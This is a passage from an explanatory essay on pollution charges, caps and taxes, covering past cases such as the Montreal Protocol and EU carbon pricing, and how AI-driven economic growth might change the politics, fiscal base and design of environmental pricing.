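Charges for other kinds of damage are rarer and mostly lower. Austria, Finland, Norway and Sweden taxed nitrogen fertiliser in the 1980s, but all four had stopped by 2010. Austria and Finland dropped their taxes as they prepared to join the European Union, where their farmers would compete with farmers who paid no such tax. Sweden's tax had raised the price by only about a fifth. India, by contrast, spends around $20 billion a year subsidising fertiliser.

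It is hard to charge farmers fairly for nitrogen pollution. Inspectors can monitor a power station's chimney, but nitrogen seeps from thousands of fields, and the damage depends on the soil, the weather and the distance to water. A fertiliser tax is easy to collect but charges careful and careless farmers the same rate. Denmark did better by limiting how much nitrogen each farm could spread, which helped to roughly halve the amount reaching its coasts after 1990. In 2024, Denmark also agreed to tax greenhouse gases from livestock starting in 2030, while New Zealand dropped its plan to charge for farm emissions.

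Denmark has taxed pesticides according to their toxicity since 2013, which gives farmers a reason to switch to less harmful ones. A few other European countries also tax pesticides, but most countries do not.

Farmers who irrigate usually pay at most for the canals and pumps, and nothing for the harm to the river. Households often resist water charges. Ireland began billing them in 2015 and suspended the bills the next year after mass protests. Australia repealed its carbon price but has done more for rivers than most countries. It limited how much water farmers could take from the Murray–Darling basin, let them trade their shares and used public money to buy some of the water back.

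A charge on plastic can work very well when it is large compared with the price of the product. Ireland's levy of 15 cents a bag cut plastic bag use by about 90% after 2002, and England's 5 pence charge, introduced in 2015, had a similar effect. For a bag that weighs 8 grams, 5 pence is more than £6,000 per tonne of plastic. Britain's tax on packaging with little recycled content started in 2022 at £200 a tonne, which adds half a penny to a 25-gram bottle. But bags are a tiny part of all plastic, and shoppers can easily bring their own. Talks on a worldwide plastics treaty ended without agreement in August 2025, mainly because oil-producing countries opposed limits on production.

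### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol is the one case in which governments reversed a worsening trend on a planetary boundary, mainly by banning products. Each country agreed to phase out its production and use of CFCs by fixed dates. Members could not trade in the chemicals with non-members, so there was little advantage in not joining. Poorer countries had more time to switch, and rich countries paid for them to do so. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

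The ban on CFCs was cheap because manufacturers could make refrigerators, spray cans and foam with other chemicals. Most people never noticed the change. The benefits were also large enough to justify a big country acting alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a US government estimate from the 1980s that put the country's own gains at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancers, and its costs at $21 billion.

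The prospect of a ban helped to create the substitutes that made the ban cheap. The chemical company DuPont stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986 as the treaty talks advanced.

The same method has worked for a climate problem. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons too. The US Senate, which has never passed a carbon price, approved that agreement in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. American manufacturers supported it because they were ready to sell the replacements.

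Solar panels and electric cars now give climate policy similar replacements for coal and petrol, but fertiliser still has none.

### Does wealth cause stricter charges?

Researchers know more about what environmental charges do than about why countries adopt them. In 2024 Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes and found that at least 17 of the schemes had reduced emissions, typically by 5 to 21%. Most of the evaluations compared polluters who faced the price with similar ones who didn't, which gives a fairly good idea of cause and effect. Researchers can't make such a comparison for national wealth, so its effect on whether countries adopt charges is less certain.

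The link between income and carbon prices depends heavily on Europe and Central Asia, which H2 Bulletin reports account for more than 85% of all carbon-pricing revenue. EU members share one carbon market, so their 27 high prices partly reflect a single decision. Voting rules also influenced that decision. The European Commission proposed a carbon tax in 1992, but taxes needed unanimous consent and some governments refused. A permit market needed only a qualified majority, so it passed.

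Changes in income also explain little about the reversals. Canada was about as rich when it dropped its consumer charge in 2025 as when it introduced the charge in 2019, and Australians did not become poor between 2012 and 2014. The government, the price of fuel or the mood of the voters had changed instead. Each case covers only a few years, so wealth could still have an effect over several decades.

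Governments also respond to each other's carbon prices. The World Bank reports that all large middle-income economies now have a carbon price or plan one. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imported steel, cement, fertiliser and some other goods, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. A government whose companies export these goods to the EU therefore has a reason to price carbon, whatever the country's income, because it can keep money that would otherwise go to the EU.

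Norway and Kuwait both grew rich on oil, so they come closest to a test of the effects of sudden wealth. Norway was already a stable democracy with strong courts when the money arrived, and it now has the highest carbon price on the World Bank's list. Kuwait has no carbon price, and its petrol is among the cheapest in the world.

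## Whether AI-made wealth would make pollution pricing easier or harder

No country has yet grown rich from AI, so forecasts of whether that wealth would make pollution pricing easier or harder rely more on argument than on historical data. Both sides have good arguments, but each argument depends on premises that may not hold.

### What a charge costs a richer household

Voters who resist a carbon charge today might barely notice it if they were much richer. Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year and its purchases cause 20 tonnes of CO2 emissions. At $100 a tonne, the charge would cost it $2,000, or 3.3% of its income. If its income rose to $300,000 and nothing else changed, the charge would be only 0.7%.

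But richer people buy more. Stern's estimates for emissions linked to industry suggest an income elasticity of about 0.9, so five times the income would mean about 4.3 times the emissions (5^0.9), or 85 tonnes.

The correct charge would probably rise as well. Economists set it equal to the damage, in money, that one more tonne does to everybody. A flood that stops work for a week costs more where wages are higher, and richer people would pay more to avoid an illness. If a tonne does the same physical damage as before,

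correct charge later = correct charge now × (income later ÷ income now)^ξ

where ξ is the income elasticity of willingness to pay. At ξ = 1, a fivefold rise in income takes the charge from $100 to $500. At the 0.59 that Drupp and colleagues found, it goes to $258.

| Household | Tonnes a year | Cost at $100 a tonne | Cost at $258 | Cost at $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income $60,000 | 20 | $2,000 (3.3%) | | |
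| Income $300,000, same emissions | 20 | $2,000 (0.7%) | $5,200 (1.7%) | $10,000 (3.3%) |
| Income $300,000, emissions rise with income | 85 | $8,500 (2.8%) | $21,900 (7.3%) | $42,500 (14%) |
| Income $300,000, clean goods replace most dirty ones | 5 | $500 (0.2%) | $1,300 (0.4%) | $2,500 (0.8%) |

As income grows, the household's pollution bill takes a smaller share of it only if the income elasticities of emissions and of the charge rate add up to less than 1. These estimates add up to about 1.5, so the share rises. Even in the most expensive case, the household keeps more than $257,000 after paying a bill of $42,500, which is over four times its original income. It could afford the bill but might still vote against it.

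### How far the correct charge would rise

The formula holds physical damage constant, but damage depends on how much the planet warms and how well people adapt. Ye and colleagues include both in their model of AI and the climate. The table compares the best carbon tax in 2100 with the damage one more tonne of emissions would do if governments kept today's weak policies.

| | Best carbon tax in 2100 | Damage per tonne in 2100 under weak policy |
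|---|---|---|
| No AI | $356 | $492 |
| Modest AI | $291 | $376 |
| Transformative AI | $557 | $4,107 |

Modest AI lowers the correct pollution charge by helping people adapt, for example through better flood warnings. Without that help, the damage per tonne under weak policy would be $531, slightly more than with no AI.

Transformative AI at first lowers the optimal pollution tax, probably in part because a dollar of damage matters less to much richer descendants. It later raises the tax, which by 2100 is about 50% higher than it would be without AI.

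With weak policy, the damage per tonne is more than seven times the best tax, because each extra tonne does more harm on a much hotter planet. A government that waits would have to justify a far larger charge to its voters. A household that emits 20 tonnes a year would do about $82,000 of damage with that year's emissions.

### Cheaper substitutes and cheaper inspection

A small pollution charge can change behaviour if a clean product costs only slightly more than a dirty one. Suppose a tonne of ordinary steel costs $600 and emits 2 tonnes of CO2, while a tonne of clean steel costs $700. A charge of $50 per tonne of CO2 closes the gap. If AI halves both costs, the gap shrinks to $50 and a charge of $25 closes it. Abundance can therefore make a modest charge more effective even if it makes dirty goods cheaper in the same proportion as clean ones.

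The opposite happens where there is no substitute. If the price of fertiliser falls from $400 a tonne to $200, a government needs a $200 tax just to stop farmers from buying more than before. That is 100% of the new price, a far higher rate than Sweden's old tax.

With AI, inspectors might be able to use cheap sensors and satellite images to estimate how much nitrogen each farm loses. Careful farmers would then pay less than careless ones. This would not help if farm lobbies persuaded legislators to ban the use of the data.

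### If wages no longer pay for government

Governments in rich countries get most of their revenue from taxes on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, asked what would replace those taxes if machines did most of the work. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

s ÷ (1 + εs)

where s is labour's share of output and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, an illustrative value, the limit is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but only 18% when it is 20%. American taxes of all kinds raise about 25% of GDP. Wage taxes alone could not match that once labour's share fell below about 29%.

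Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxes on environmental and other external damage "can raise only limited revenue", though a government that needs new revenue might still welcome a pollution tax. Rough arithmetic supports their warning. A charge of $100 per tonne on all 38 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 would raise $3.8 trillion, or about 3.5% of world output. If the charge cut emissions by three quarters, revenue would drop below 1% of today's output. A finance ministry that depended on the money would also have a reason to let some pollution continue.

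Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely on consumption taxes instead. If the United States replaced all its taxes with a single consumption tax, the rate would be about 37.5%. A uniform tax charges the same rate on a steak and a haircut, so it gives people no reason to choose the less harmful one. It also exempts what businesses buy for production. In an industrial explosion, most output would go into new factories and power plants, and a consumption tax would leave nearly all of that output untaxed.

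They also favour taxing land at its unimproved value, because the tax can't reduce the supply of land. This could harm wildlife, since owing tax on valuable forest land gives the owner a reason to develop it. An exemption for wild land would solve the problem.

Korinek and Lockwood's paper sets aside the use of taxes to steer behaviour, so it doesn't forecast what would happen to pollution charges. Still, a government that had to rebuild its tax system could add such charges at the same time. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that personal income tax and value added tax both followed major economic shifts, "sometimes belatedly".

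The loss of wage taxes could also raise the best carbon tax. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) cites an estimate by Barrage that the best carbon tax is 8 to 24% lower when other taxes already distort people's choices. If those distortions disappeared, it would rise by 9 to 32%. But new taxes would distort choices too, so the actual rise could be smaller.

### Owners, displaced workers and dividends

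AI's gains may go mostly to the people who own the machines. A few rich owners can organise against a pollution charge more easily than millions of households can organise for it. Binder adds that governments have historically needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave citizens some power over them. Rulers with oil revenue can often ignore their people, and Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

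This is a serious danger for pollution charges, because the people harmed by pollution would have less influence over the people who permit it. But the danger depends on citizens losing their votes or votes no longer mattering. Where elections still decide who governs, inequality could also create a large majority in favour of a charge.

In a hypothetical town of ten households, one owns the robots and causes 132 tonnes of CO2 a year. The other nine have lost their jobs, live on $30,000 each and cause 12 tonnes each. A charge of $100 a tonne raises $24,000, which the town returns as an equal dividend of $2,400 per household. Each displaced household pays $1,200 in charges, so its net gain is $1,200, or 4% of its income. The owner's net loss is $10,800. Korinek and Lockwood also make the general point that equal payments turn a flat tax into a progressive one.

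Dividends would be larger still in an industrial explosion. Much of the pollution would come from building factories, so builders would pay much of the charge while households received the money. Lack of trust is the main problem with dividends, as surveys in Canada and France showed. People without wages might follow a dividend more closely, especially if it made up much of their income, but nobody has tested this.

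AI's owners also have a shared interest in a stable climate. In Ye and colleagues' transformative case, the best share of output to invest in AI by 2100 is 5.1% under weak climate policy and 12.7% when governments hold warming below 2°C, because climate damage reduces what the investments earn. However, these figures are what a single planner would choose for the whole world, and any one company still does better if its rivals pay for the clean-up.

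### The fear of falling behind

Governments may refuse to charge their industries for pollution if they expect rival countries to overtake them. *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates the danger with two automated countries of equal size. One reinvests everything it makes and grows at a continuous rate of 0.80 a year, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.40. After two years, the first produces about 2.2 times as much as the second (e^0.8).

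A country that stopped reinvesting half its output would give up far more than an ordinary pollution charge requires. The table also includes a country that spends 5% of its output on environmental protection and reinvests the rest.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth rate | Output after 2 years (start = 1) | Output after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 5.0 | 55 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 4.6 | 45 |
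| 50% | 0.40 | 2.2 | 7 |

Spending 5% on protection leaves the country 8% behind after two years and 18% behind after five. Most governments could accept that, though a government at war might not. The charge itself may cost less than the table shows, because the government can reinvest the tax revenue, and the economy loses only what companies spend on polluting less.

Binder estimates that switching from fossil fuels to nuclear power lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50. After two years, a country that switched would be 44% behind one that didn't. The fear of falling behind is therefore a stronger argument against an early ban on fossil fuels than against charges for most other environmental damage.

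Whether a lead would last also matters. RAND has built a model of two competing economies to study when a temporary lead in AI becomes a lasting advantage. Its analysts warn against both overreacting to leads that would fade and missing the conditions in which an early advantage becomes permanent. If a country that falls behind can catch up later, a few years of slower growth does little harm, but if it can't, each government has a strong reason to grow first and clean up afterwards.

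Companies could also move their factories abroad to escape a charge. A large market can prevent much of this by applying its carbon charge to imports, as the EU now does. But border charges don't apply to steel that a country uses at home to build more factories, and an industrial explosion would use most of its steel that way.

### When output doubles faster than laws change

The EU took 13 years to get from its first proposal for a carbon tax to a working carbon market. In that time, an economy growing 2% a year would become 1.3 times as large, one growing 5% a year 1.9 times as large, and one doubling every two years 90 times as large.

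Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency. In 2022, EU governments agreed to a levy on energy companies' windfall profits less than a month after the Commission proposed it. But energy bills were soaring and the levy fell on unpopular companies, so this case is a poor guide to how quickly governments would charge for nitrogen pollution or habitat loss.

Governments would also have some time at the start of an industrial explosion, since Binder expects the first doubling of energy production to take about four years. A government that started drafting a law when the boom began might finish before the fastest growth. It would do better to pass a law beforehand that tightens automatically as pollution rises.

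### Caps or taxes when growth is uncertain

A tax sets the price of pollution and lets the amount vary, while a cap sets the amount and, if companies can trade permits, lets the market set the price. A government could get the same result with either if it knew exactly what every cut in pollution would cost. Because it doesn't, the results differ when the economy grows faster or slower than expected.

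Suppose a government expects modest growth and sets a pollution tax of $100 a tonne, and emissions per unit of output fall by 5% a year. If output instead grows by 30% a year for five years, emissions nearly triple. A cap would hold emissions steady, and the price of a permit would rise until companies polluted less or built less. If growth is slower than expected, a cap works less well than a tax. The price in the EU's carbon market fell below €5 a tonne in 2013, after a recession had left companies with spare permits.

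In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a cap is better than a tax when extra pollution quickly becomes much more harmful, and that a tax is better when extra cuts quickly become much more expensive. For CO2 this has usually favoured a tax, because one year's emissions add only about 2.4 ppm to the air and hardly change the damage from the next tonne.

An industrial explosion would weaken that reasoning. If fossil emissions grew at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year, after three years they would be adding about 26 ppm a year. A mistake in the tax rate could then do lasting harm before a government corrected it.

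Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (2018), argue that Weitzman's rule fails for climate change even without explosive growth. New technology spreads gradually and stays in use, and CO2 stays in the atmosphere for a long time. A technological surprise therefore changes both the cost of cutting emissions and the damage emissions do for years to come. Karp and Traeger find that this effect can matter as much as the slopes in Weitzman's rule. AI is likely to produce such surprises.

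Studies of ordinary booms and recessions tend to favour taxes. Grodecka and Kuralbayeva (2015) found that a fixed carbon price does better than a fixed emissions cap when productivity fluctuates, and that the ideal carbon tax hardly changes over the cycle. *How should environmental policy respond to business cycles?* concludes that the best tax rises in a boom, but that the best cap also loosens because cutting pollution costs more then. EconPol's *Economic Upswing Cycles Are a Strong Driver of Carbon Emissions* also proposes higher carbon taxes in good times. Loosening a cap during a boom suits an ordinary cycle, because the cap tightens again in the next recession, but in an industrial explosion the cap would keep loosening as the economy grew.

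Governments can combine the two approaches. *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* (2010) proposes a tax rate that rises with total emissions, or a permit market in which the government adjusts the number of permits to produce the same price. For example, a charge might be $100 a tonne at today's emissions and rise to $200 if they doubled. California and Quebec already set a minimum price at their permit auctions. The damage from CO2 rises with the amount already in the air, so a rising charge matches the damage more closely than a fixed one. It can also increase during a boom without a new vote.

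For nitrogen, the main uncertainty is which users cause the harm. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator who knows a product's average damage but not which users cause it, and who wants the best worst-case result. That regulator should cap how much each user may consume. A fertiliser tax would fail badly if the farmers most willing to pay it were also those whose fertiliser did the most harm, such as farmers beside a bay. A uniform tax would be better if the farmers most willing to pay were known to do the least harm per bag.

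Kang's ceiling applies to each user, so it supports policies like Denmark's limits on individual farms more than it supports a market in permits. It is less relevant to CO2, because every tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. Better monitoring would weaken the case for ceilings by showing regulators which farms do the damage.

### The post-growth alternative

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the economy's goal of endless growth is a more basic problem than the choice between caps and taxes. They think AI built in such an economy will serve that goal at the expense of people and the planet. If growth became explosive, they expect its scale to outweigh any gains in efficiency. They add that very cheap goods could encourage people to look for meaning in consumption, and that without limits the extra resource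 use could cause ecological collapse.

O'Neill and colleagues add that better technology won't solve a problem that is mainly political. They blame economic structures, misinformation and vested interests for the continued burning of fossil fuels, even though renewable power is already cheaper.

O'Neill and colleagues draw their remedy from post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. Its supporters argue that growth is closely tied to energy and material use, and that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met. O'Neill and colleagues want societies to aim for enough for everyone within the planetary boundaries. They would cap energy and material use, including data centres' energy use, and they also support pollution taxes. They would share the gains through a job guarantee, shorter working hours and limits on very high incomes. Citizens'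 assemblies would have a say in how societies use AI, and an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, could develop it.

The argument about scale is strong if output grows 30% a year, the case its proponents fear most, because no economy has cut environmental pressure per unit of output fast enough, across a broad range of activities, to offset that growth. A binding cap fully solves the rebound problem, because extra demand raises the permit price instead of the damage. The package also promises work and income to displaced workers, whose opposition could block a pollution charge.

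The case for capping energy use is less convincing at ordinary rates of growth. The rebound effect usually cancels only part of an efficiency gain, and halting Britain's growth would have closed little of the gap to its carbon target. An energy cap would also restrict solar power as well as coal. Caps on CO2, nitrogen and cleared land would limit the harm more directly and leave people free to use clean energy.

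The politics are harder still, because governments that have struggled to keep a carbon price would also have to limit incomes and resource use. A country that gave up growth while others kept growing would fall further behind than Binder's country that reinvests half. After two years, a rival that started at the same size and reinvested everything would produce five times as much. An international laboratory could ease this competition if rival powers joined, but O'Neill and colleagues don't explain why they would.

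Ye and colleagues provide the best numerical case for pricing pollution while letting the economy grow. In their transformative scenario, the optimal carbon tax cuts the climate cost of AI from about a quarter of its economic gains to about 1%, and the economy still grows rapidly.

That result covers only the climate, and the model includes a technology that can eliminate any remaining emissions at a high enough price. Nobody has a comparable technology for replacing an extinct species or growing crops without nitrogen. Without substitutes, a price can work only by making people consume less, and firm limits on the damage look safer.

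Like the economists who favour pricing, O'Neill and colleagues would make polluters pay, though the two groups use different language. Even a cap creates a price if permits can be traded. The groups disagree mainly about whether a rich society should still try to grow once it has limited the damage. A government could adopt strict caps without settling that question, because the caps would hold whether or not output grew.
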